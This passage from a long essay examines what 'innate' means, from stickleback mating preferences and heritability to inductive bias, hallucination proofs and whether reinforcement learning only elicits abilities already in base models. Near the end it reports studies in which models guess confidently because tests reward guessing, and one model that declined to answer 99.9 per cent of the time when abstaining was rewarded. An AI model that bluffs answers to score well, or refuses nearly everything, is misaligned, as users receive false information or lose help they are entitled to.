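His own example is weaker than he supposed. Mameli and Bateson note that nobody has replicated Tinbergen's famous experiment on how male sticklebacks respond to red. A better example comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Browne quotes. About 8,000 years ago, in one system of streams on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-west of the United States, predators drove the evolution of male sticklebacks with black bellies instead of red. When females from these streams could choose freely between a black male and a red one, they chose the red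 male five times out of six. They had had no opportunity to learn that red marks a good mate, and whatever they had learned from the males around them should have favoured black. Their preference is hard to explain unless it dates from thousands of generations ago, when the males still had red bellies.

Browne accepts that selection explains the preference but denies that the fish has any information about past males. A scientist can learn about past climates from tree rings, but that doesn't mean the tree has any knowledge of them. The female's genes contribute to her response to red, and the history of selection explains why those genes are common. Browne thinks that saying she inherits information about red males is only a colourful way of saying that her preference is an adaptation. The objection is fair, but Lorenz can drop the idea of information as a further thing inside the fish and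 still keep the contrast between selection and learning.

Lehrman's own reply, in 1970, further challenged the fourth step. Lorenz needs to separate experiences that supply information from those that only keep an animal alive and growing, but Lehrman thought the two lay on a continuum. The ducklings' experience falls in between. Hearing their own calls does not teach them what an adult sounds like, but it does more than keep them alive and growing.

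The third step is also doubtful. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators. Its offspring then grow armour too, even if they detect no predators. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* notes that Lorenz would have to call the offspring's armour innate, because they inherited the information. But the information is about predators the mother detected during her life, so it came neither from the offspring's learning nor from selection on distant ancestors.

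Even so, the reply does explain why the preference evolved. "The females prefer red because selection favoured ancestors that mated with red males" gives a cause that is distinct from the preference. It also explains why they prefer red to black, and it implies that females raised without males will show the same preference. A breeder could in principle test it further by selecting for something else. But it leaves Kuo's question of how a particular egg becomes a fish that responds to red entirely unanswered.

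### Attempts to define "innate"

Philosophers and scientists have kept trying to define "innate" exactly. Mameli and Bateson collected 26 definitions and found a problem with every one. Some, such as "produced by genes alone", apply to no trait, while others, such as "influenced by genes", apply to every trait.

On one of the more promising definitions, a trait is innate if every normal member of the species develops it. Stephen Stich proposed a similar definition in 1975 but also saw the problem with it. Everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but they learn this by drinking. André Ariew gave a counterexample that doesn't involve belief. Healthy people all have much the same kinds of gut bacteria, but they pick them up from outside. The definition also leaves out rare genetic diseases, which most people would call innate.

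An adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because natural selection favoured it, may still have to be learned. This is a problem for the proposal that innate traits are adaptations. Ospreys, for example, learn through long practice to catch live fish from the surface of the water with their talons. Mameli and Bateson imagine a mutation that made some early ospreys inclined to learn this skill. Those birds ate better and left more young, so the skill spread along with the gene. Fish-catching would then be a standard adaptation, even though every osprey has to learn it.

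Ariew bases his own definition on an idea from the embryologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. In a deep valley, the ball reaches the same place even if something jolts it on the way. Waddington called this kind of development canalised. Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is buffered in this way against changes in the environment. He does not count a trait as innate if it appears everywhere only because the environmental feature it depends on is always present.

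Celia Moore's experiments on rats show why that condition matters. A male rat can copulate only if certain groups of nerve cells in his spinal cord have developed in the male way, which depends on how much his mother licked his genital area when he was a pup. Mothers lick male pups more because males produce more of a chemical that prompts licking. Practically every male rat gets the licking and grows up able to mate, but his development needs it, so the ability is not innate by Ariew's definition. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery think most people would call it innate. Ariew replies that he wants to describe a research strategy, studying the mind as biologists study legs and livers, rather than capture everyday usage.

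That defence is reasonable, but it leaves two difficulties. First, there is no single degree to which a trait resists "the environment". A male brown-headed cowbird's song depends little on hearing other males and a good deal on how females respond, whereas a song sparrow's depends heavily on hearing other males. Which species has the more innate song depends on the factor the researcher picks. Second, the explanation can be circular, like the one Molière mocked. Saying that a trait develops reliably because it is canalised explains nothing if "canalised" only means that it develops reliably. Biologists generally treat canalisation as something to explain, and look for mechanisms such as spare copies of genes or feedback between genes.

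Richard Samuels argues that when psychologists call a trait innate, they mean that no psychological process explains how people came to have it. Learning, perception and reasoning don't explain it, though biology may. By itself, this definition would wrongly count some effects of brain injury as innate. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American railway worker, reportedly had a different personality after an iron rod went through the front of his brain, and no psychological process produced the change. Samuels therefore adds that an innate trait must be part of normal development, but critics ask what "normal" means.

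Of these definitions, Samuels's makes clearest what the word "innate" leaves unexplained. Under it, calling a trait innate rules out learning as the cause and leaves Kuo's question for biologists to answer. The definition also fits the research that made innateness respectable again. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear does not contain enough evidence to settle which sentences are grammatical, so they must have innate knowledge of grammar. If he was right, every normal childhood is in effect a deprivation experiment, because children come to know the grammar of their language without enough evidence to learn it from. His argument concerns what children could not have learned from the speech around them, and does not explain how the brain develops whatever they use instead.

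### Whether to keep the word

Griffiths thinks no definition will help, because people already have a concept of innateness and will keep reverting to it. That concept combines three separate ideas: that a trait is typical of the species, that it serves a purpose, and that the environment cannot easily change it. He and his colleagues gave people descriptions of birdsong that varied on these three points, and found that each made people more likely to call the song innate. When other researchers asked scientists the same questions, the answers followed the same pattern, although the sample was fairly small.

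Mameli and Bateson reach a similar conclusion by examining 26 definitions of innateness. Eight of them pick out a property worth studying, but nobody has shown that the eight properties go together. A researcher who finds that a trait appears early in life may call it innate and then assume that experience has little effect on it. Patrick Bateson's work on imprinting, the process by which many young birds come to recognise a parent, is evidence against that assumption. Imprinting happens very early but depends closely on what the bird sees. He advised colleagues to say what they mean, even if it takes more words.

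Fiona Cowie defends the word "innate" by arguing that vague concepts can lead to good research, and points to the work on language that Chomsky inspired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the instinct theorists before 1920 were productive too, and that hardly anyone now cites them. Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks the properties associated with innateness do go together in psychology, if not in biology. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* reassesses the twentieth-century arguments against instinct, and Kohn reports that innateness is back in favour in several fields, including AI, where some researchers want to copy animals' supposed innate programs. Bateson's advice still seems right wherever a researcher has measured something specific. Evidence could disprove the claim that cowbirds sing recognisably without having heard other males, but adding "so the song is innate"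 only invites readers to infer things that nobody has tested.

Peter Marler, who studied birdsong for half a century, offered a milder defence. He agreed with Lehrman that sorting behaviour into learned and innate is unproductive in the long run, but thought the words might still mark places on a scale, with some behaviour depending more on nature and some more on nurture. Many people have such a scale in mind when they ask how much of a trait is due to genes.

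### How much is due to the genes

Geneticists have a tool that shows what is wrong with the question. A norm of reaction gives, for one genotype (one particular set of genes), the trait that develops in each environment. If *P* is the trait, *G* the genotype and *E* the environment, then *P* = *f*(*G*, *E*), and the norm of reaction for a genotype is what this function gives when *G* stays fixed and *E* varies. Here are the norms of two imaginary varieties of plant, with heights in centimetres:

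| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 40 | 80 |
| Variety B | 50 | 60 |

A plant of variety A in rich soil is 80 cm tall, and a plant of variety B in poor soil is 50 cm tall. To find out how much of the 30 cm difference is due to the genes, we can start from the shorter plant and change one thing at a time. If we change the variety first, the height falls to 40 cm and the richer soil then raises it to 80 cm, so the genes contribute −10 cm and the soil 40 cm. If we change the soil first, the height rises to 60 cm and the change of variety then raises it to 80 cm, so the genes contribute 20 cm and the soil 10 cm. Both calculations are correct, and no fact about the plants makes one order better than the other.

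The way a difference in height divides between genes and soil depends on which change comes first, because the two norms cross, with B taller in poor soil and A taller in rich soil. If B grew to 90 cm in rich soil, the norms would be parallel. B would be 10 cm taller than A in both soils, each variety would gain 40 cm from the better soil, and any difference would divide the same way in either order. Even then, only the difference could be divided, not a single plant's 90 cm, since the plant would not have grown at all without soil. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real norms of reaction are unlikely to be parallel.

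Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that goes with genetic differences. Its value depends on the population, so it can't measure how innate a trait is in an individual, though people often use it that way. In a field of rich soil with both varieties, all the variation in height is genetic, so heritability is 100 per cent. In a field with only variety A and both kinds of soil, it is zero. With equal numbers of all four combinations, it is about 3 per cent. A plant of variety A in rich soil could stand in any of these fields and would be 80 cm tall in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving all children equally good schooling would raise the heritability of IQ. It would remove some of the environmental differences between children without making any child's intelligence more innate.

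The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested that the old idea of innateness can be kept, at most, as a flat norm of reaction, which means that the trait comes out the same in every environment within some range. He didn't specify the range, and whether a trait counts as innate depends on it. As far as anyone knows, a child's limbs develop the same way however much television the mother watches during pregnancy, but not if she takes thalidomide. Once we know which changes in the environment affect the limbs, calling them innate adds nothing to our understanding of how they develop.

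## What "built-in" can mean for a trained model

People who call a trait of an AI model "built-in" or "inherent" may mean that the architecture fixes the trait, that the starting weights already contain it, that almost any training data would produce it, or that no further training could remove it. Researchers can often test each of these claims separately.

| Claim | How to test it | What would count against it |
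|---|---|---|
| The architecture fixes the trait | Train the same architecture from other starting weights and on other data | A version without the trait |
| The starting weights contain it | Keep the architecture and data, and change only the starting weights | The trait appears just the same |
| Almost any training data produces it | Train copies on very different data, including data with no direct examples of the trait | The trait appears with only some kinds of data |
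| No training can remove it | Try to train it away | One successful attempt |

If the architecture strictly fixes a trait, the trait will appear whatever the data and survive any training. Otherwise, a trait can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, a habit that every large body of text produces might disappear after a little fine-tuning.

The trigram model, a simple language model common in the 1980s, has a flaw built into its architecture. It predicts each word from only the previous two. OpenAI's paper on hallucination gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however it is trained.

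Other flaws only look built in. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The model receives chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than single letters, but this doesn't fully explain the error, because DeepSeek-R1, a step-by-step reasoning model from the same company, gets the answer right by spelling the word out first.

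Whether a skill was in the starting weights depends on which stage of training the speaker means. Pre-training usually starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from the weights of a pre-trained base model. Someone fine-tuning a model can therefore call a skill built-in even though the model learned it during pre-training.

### Architecture or starting weights

Researchers discuss these questions in terms of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner sees that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner might guess "3,4 -> 5", treating the symbols as numbers in order. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", favouring strings that share characters with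 the example. Both guesses fit the evidence, so the difference must come from the learners' inductive biases.

People often credit such preferences to the architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether they belong there by comparing four architectures:

- multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and assume nothing about how the input is laid out
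- convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image
- LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory
- transformers

They trained each architecture in the usual way from random weights, and also from starting weights that they had optimised by meta-learning. In meta-learning, the computer takes a network with starting weights θ, lets it make one step of gradient descent on a few examples of a task, and measures its error on further examples of the same task. It then adjusts θ so that the error after that single step will be lower next time. Over thousands of tasks, it looks for the θ that makes the average of *L*(test) as small as possible, where *L*(test) is the error of a network with the weights

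θ′ = θ − α · ∂*L*(train)/∂θ

The team kept each architecture fixed but tried it in 16 sizes, picked the best after 10,000 rounds and trained it further. They repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds, which produced 430 meta-trained models.

The clearest results come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. A network saw five examples each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then had to classify new ones, so guessing would give 5 per cent. These are the percentages that each architecture got right:

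| | Random starting weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

In the second column, the transformer with different starting weights came close to the convolutional network, so the first column's results don't show that transformers are inherently bad at learning characters from a few examples. In an easier task, the networks had to learn a rule, such as "red and not striped", from examples of simple objects. With five examples, the gap between the best and worst combinations of architecture and input format shrank from about ten percentage points to less than four.

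Architecture still mattered. LSTMs still did poorly on Omniglot even with meta-learned weights. When meta-learning covered only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost about five points and the transformer lost 34, so a suitable architecture made up for some of what the training tasks left out.

In the third task, the networks had to work out from noisy examples which divisor was producing a series of remainders. After meta-learning on divisors up to 20, every architecture failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40, and did worse than the same architecture given random weights and ten ordinary training steps. With 100 examples in binary form, the LSTM's average squared error was 113 when it started from meta-learned weights and 22 when it started from random ones. The meta-learned LSTM kept fitting patterns like those of the divisors it had been trained on, even though the new examples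 indicated different ones.

A statement like "transformers have a bias towards *X*" is incomplete unless it specifies the transformers' starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains these networks only weakly compared with starting weights, except when a task is far from those used in meta-learning. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of starting weights, because the method also learned α, which sets the size and direction of each weight's update. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Even with these limitations, the results contradict the view that each architecture has its own fixed set of preferences.

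The biases in the meta-learned weights also came from data, in this case the earlier tasks. They are innate with respect to the new task in roughly the way Lorenz thought a stickleback's response to red was innate, because selection had shaped it before the individual learned anything.

### Which languages a network learns easily

The innate grammar that Chomsky proposed for children would be the strictest kind of inductive bias, because it would rule out whole classes of language. In 2023 Chomsky and colleagues argued in the *New York Times* that language models have fundamentally different biases from people. One way to test this is to train models on "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to obey. In 2024 Kallini and colleagues scrambled English text in systematic ways and found that models learned the scrambled text less easily than ordinary English.

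Their experiment did not identify what made the scrambled languages hard. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, suspected that it was how well nearby words predict each other. They measured this with *m*-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who can see only the *m* − 1 symbols before it:

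*H* = Σ *P*(*c*) · *H*(next symbol | *c*)

The sum runs over every possible sequence *c* of *m* − 1 symbols. The local entropy is zero if the previous *m* − 1 symbols always determine the next one, and three bits if they always leave eight equally likely options.

One of their scrambling rules moves the words in even positions to the front, so that "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "cat on mat the sat the". Anyone who knows the rule can restore the original, so the scrambled language is no more uncertain overall than English, but each word is less useful for predicting the next. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse as local entropy rose. To rule out a quirk of English or of the scrambling rules, Someya and colleagues repeated the test on artificial languages produced by simple random machines, whose entropy they could calculate exactly, and found the same trend. Since two such different architectures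 share this preference, it is not specific to transformers. It could come from something they have in common, such as gradient descent, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) ran a deprivation experiment in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs", and generally put the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then words like "these". People who learn an invented language tend to prefer orders that follow this nesting even if they have only seen one modifier at a time. The researchers took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and broke up every noun phrase they found with more than one such modifier, so that the models never saw two together. They trained models of three sizes, with five seeds each, and compared the probabilities that the models gave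 to 150 pairs of phrases. The models favoured the human-like order in 70 to 76 per cent of pairs.

Frequency does not obviously account for the models' preference, and neither does the strength of association between particular nouns and modifiers, which some linguists had proposed as the source of the human preference. The models also did not fully match people, since their preference was weakest for combinations like "these fluffy dogs", where the human preference is usually strongest.

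Lehrman's point about deprivation experiments applies here. The result shows that models do not need direct examples of the order, but not that they would prefer it whatever their data. All the models were trained on English text, and something else in that text may have supplied the pattern. To show that almost any data would be enough, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on languages with different word orders, or on text without other kinds of indirect evidence.

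Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, conclude more broadly from results like these that the biases needed to learn a language don't have to be specific to language or rule anything out absolutely. They accept that such biases are necessary and that people may be born with some. Older theories held that a child sets a few switches in a fixed grammar. In a large network, the biases work more like prior odds, making some grammars easier to learn without forbidding the others, and many also help with tasks other than language. The paper's main example is a preference for predictable neighbours.

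They also mention a case in which a bias came from the training objective rather than the architecture or the starting weights. Researchers had found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues later got networks to learn the structural rule from the same examples by changing the training objective.

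Futrell and Mahowald were replying to 25 commentaries on an earlier article, and several of the commentators disagree with them:

- Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has a hard limit, since there are always hypotheses it can't represent. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is true but trivial, because what a large network learns depends far more on its preferences within the limit than on the limit itself.
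- Bowers and Mitchell say that Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who were co-authors of that study, reply that all the scrambled versions were harder.
- Other critics think a model that can learn impossible languages at all has little to teach us about people. Futrell and Mahowald answer that people may be able to learn them too, and cite a 2003 experiment in which volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

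The critics' best point may be that language models learn from far more words than children do. Griffiths and colleagues note that the models train on trillions of words, whereas a child learns from perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models limited to that much text are far less impressive. So the results of soft biases with trillions of words do not settle what they could achieve with as few as a child gets. The word-order experiment used 100 million tokens, which is close to the human range, but it concerns one small part of grammar and the models went through the text up to 40 times. Language models show that a learner can acquire most of a language without a fixed grammar, but not whether children have one.

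### Whether "inductive bias" explains anything

Suppose two rules fit a network's training data, the network learns one of them, and someone says its inductive bias is the reason. Inductive bias is by definition whatever led the network to learn that rule instead of the other, so no evidence could show the statement to be false. The label doesn't explain why the network learned that rule, or help anyone work out what to change to get the other one.

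The phrase is more informative if there is doubt about whether the data allowed both rules. "It was the network's bias and not the data" could then be false, because someone might find a clue in the training text that ruled out one of the rules. The phrase therefore identifies a kind of cause. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for such clues by searching their corpus for phrases like "those two", in which a number takes the place of the noun, and found none.

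Once researchers name a particular bias, the statement can pass all three tests. "Networks learn this language less well than English because its neighbouring words are harder to predict from each other" gives a reason for a difference between two languages. It names something researchers can change, as Someya and colleagues did, and it predicts how well networks will learn untested languages. It explains why one language is harder than another, but not why networks depend on neighbouring words.

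"Because it is a transformer" can also explain a result if changing the architecture changes that result and changing the starting weights does not. By this test, it would not have explained the transformer's poor score in the Omniglot experiment.

### The argument that hallucination is innate

Hallucination is a harder case, because here the claim of innateness comes with a proof. The argument of Xu and colleagues runs as follows:

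1. A language model is a computable function, which means a program that takes in any string of text and always returns another.
2. Every string has exactly one correct output. Call the function that gives it *f*.
3. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one string.
4. It is possible to put all the models of a given kind, at every stage of training, in one endless list. This is true of all current language models, because the time they take is limited in a way that makes such a list possible.
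5. It is also possible to list all the strings. Now choose *f* so that its answer to the first string differs from the first model's, its answer to the second string differs from the second model's, and so on.
6. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one string.
7. This formal world is part of the real world, so real language models must hallucinate too.

The fifth step uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. With three imaginary models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

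| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth (*f*) | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so each model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues also prove that each model is wrong about infinitely many strings, by making *f* differ from the answers of more and more models as the list of strings goes on.

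The mathematics is sound, but the last step of the argument is doubtful. The proof starts with a list of models, and the truth is then defined so that it contradicts them. This shows that every model would get some possible set of truths wrong. It doesn't show that a model is wrong about anything people actually ask, because real facts, such as people's birthdays, weren't chosen to contradict the models.

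Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that are beyond any current model. One is to write out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for *n* = 50 means about a million billion strings. They acknowledge that their result does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Most everyday examples are of this kind, such as getting a birthday wrong, since looking one up requires hardly any computation.

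The proof also applies to every computer program that answers questions. It therefore fails the contrast test when the question is why language models make things up and a well-kept database does not, or why some models do so more than others. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post, quoted figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know 94 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 did so 28 per cent of the time. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that by November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2 per cent on an updated version of the test. A limitation that all models share can't account for differences of this size.

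Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof and strengthen it by constructing a single *f* that every possible model gets wrong infinitely often. But infinitely many strings can still be very improbable. A model that erred only on questions more than a million words long would err on infinitely many questions, and nobody would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with suitable training methods and enough good data, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as we like. "Enough" may be more data than anyone could collect, so the result doesn't guarantee that real models can get there. It does support their main point, that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm and not the diagonal argument.

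Whether a model has to answer is still in dispute. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a mistake unless it is the one correct output. But Xu and colleagues say in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not cover models that can consult outside sources of knowledge.

### Facts that appear only once

The main rival account comes from Adam Kalai and his co-authors. OpenAI released it in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

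Their account starts with pre-training, and assumes that every sentence in the training text is true. Imagine a test that mixes true sentences with an equal number of plausible false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a sentence as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong verdicts) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

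Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid sentences divided by the number of false ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains about a fifth of the time when they predict a 20 per cent chance. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the sentences above the cut-off, rescaling it would lower the loss. So if nothing in the data separates true sentences from false ones, the model gets about half the verdicts wrong and most of what it generates on the subject is false.

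Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. A method devised by Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here that share is 20 per cent, so about 20 per cent of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. The model cannot work out those dates. If it names a date anyway, it will be right about once in 365 times, and its error rate over all the questions will be about 19.9 per cent.

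The guaranteed minimum is a little lower, because the theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 18 per cent with 100 million statements and about 8 per cent with one million.

This account passes the contrast test because it explains why models invent birthdays for obscure people but not for Einstein, whose birthday appears many times in the data. It identifies something to change, how often a fact occurs in the data, and it predicts more errors about rarer subjects. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested six models and found that hallucination was roughly two to three times as common for the least popular quarter of subjects as for the best-handled quarter. One eight-billion-weight model had rates of 89 and 32 per cent.

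The account does not cover every hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles. Yet models became notorious for inventing references, so those errors need another explanation, such as a model that fits its data poorly or falsehoods in the training text.

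For the facts it covers, the argument supports one of the four claims about what is built in, that almost any realistic text would produce hallucinations in a base model. The result depends on the training objective and on rare facts, not on the transformer architecture or mistakes in the data. Kalai and his co-authors say this too, but they also say that some training could remove the problem. A program that answered only from a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

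That example proves less than it may seem to, since few people would want such a program. The OpenAI paper itself cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can avoid hallucination entirely, but it may have to leave out many valid statements to do so.

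### Rewarding "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his co-authors think it often fails to because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores will favour models that guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

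They propose penalising mistakes and telling the model the scoring rule. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, it should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* at 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

Several experiments in 2026 changed the reward in this way, and most reduced wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model with four billion weights on multiple-choice medical questions. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, but the model declined to answer 41 per cent of the questions and its accuracy fell. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model hardly ever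 said "I don't know", so there were almost no such answers to reward.

Too large a reward for refusing to answer can also make a model useless. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studied models that search for information and found that a reward of only 0.05 points for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the most exact test. It trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. The model started out right 70.1 per cent of the time, so answering should on average score higher than declining as long as λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Below that value the model kept answering, as predicted. At four times that value, it declined even problems it had always solved before.

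This is good evidence that the reward affects how willing a model is to guess, but weaker evidence that changing the reward teaches a model to recognise what it doesn't know. With penalties below 2.34, the model still answered most of the problems that it had earlier got wrong too often for answering to be worth the risk of a penalty. The penalty seems to have had more effect on the model's general tendency to answer than on its judgement of particular problems.

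Getting a model to follow a stated confidence requirement has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that when another team tried this earlier, the hallucination rate stayed about the same whatever confidence the instructions specified.

Besides these points about rewards in training, Kalai and his co-authors make a claim about the whole field, that hallucination persists because the best-known tests reward guessing. Testing this claim would mean changing those tests and seeing whether developers then produced different models. Hallucination rates have already fallen sharply in some commercial models. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's own tests put the factual error rate of GPT-6.1 Terra at 16.7 per cent, down from 53.6. Outsiders don't know what the company changed,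 so they can't tell whether grading played a part.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can help only if something in the model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The method in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* used the model's confidence to decide when it should decline, and hallucination fell well below the untrained level in all six models. But the models still gave wrong answers to 39 per cent of all questions, and in nearly all of those cases their confidence was too high for the method to flag the answer.

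## Abilities said to be already in the base model

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics and code in a short time. Many researchers explain this by saying the ability was already in the base model. They call it *latent* and say the later training *elicited*, *unlocked* or *amplified* it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim about facts, concluding that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model recall things it had stored but rarely produced.

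An ability said to be already in the base model is built in only relative to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so the claim doesn't explain how the ability first arose. But it does attribute the ability to pre-training rather than reinforcement learning. That attribution could be false, so the claim at least identifies a kind of cause.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) calls the two sides of the dispute the "sharpening" and "creation" views. On the sharpening view, reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. On the creation view, it can also combine old skills into new ones. To decide between them, researchers need a way to detect an ability a model rarely shows.

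### Many attempts at one problem

Their usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. A model picks each token partly at random, so its attempts differ. If each has the same chance *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and researchers average the result over all the problems in a test, as in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026).

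Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6 per cent, so pass@256, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 99 per cent. If reinforcement learning then raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, to 60 per cent, pass@256 hardly changes. People will therefore think the model has learned to solve the problem if they look only at pass@1, but that it already could if they look at pass@256.

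Random guessing also does well with enough attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being right each time. Its chance of being right at least once is 23 per cent in 256 attempts and 63 per cent in 1,000. The program has no latent ability in mathematics, so a high pass@*k* is good evidence of ability only if the reasoning behind the correct answers is also sound.

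The phrase "already there" is also hard to interpret because a language model gives every token some probability above zero, and so gives some probability to every possible solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as *k* grows without limit, pass@*k* becomes the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. By that standard, even an untrained model can already solve every problem. If it treats 50,000 tokens as equally likely, it will write a particular 200-token proof about once in 10^940 attempts. The claim that the base model could already do something is therefore informative only with the number of attempts needed. *Beyond Pass@k* suggests instead measuring how many problems a model solves with at least a chosen level of reliability.

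### The case for sharpening

The most influential evidence for the sharpening view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. After the training, models did better with one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the percentages for one model with seven billion weights, on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

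| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the 25 they checked had at least one sound solution.

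They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every *k*, so pass@*k* can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

This is strong evidence that most of the improvement in pass@1 came from problems the base models could sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues also conclude, on thinner evidence, that all the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Part of that evidence is an analysis of the probability a base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and it covered only two problems. Some of the tests also left little room for new abilities to show. On one, the seven-billion-weight base model already scored 96.2 per cent at 256 attempts.

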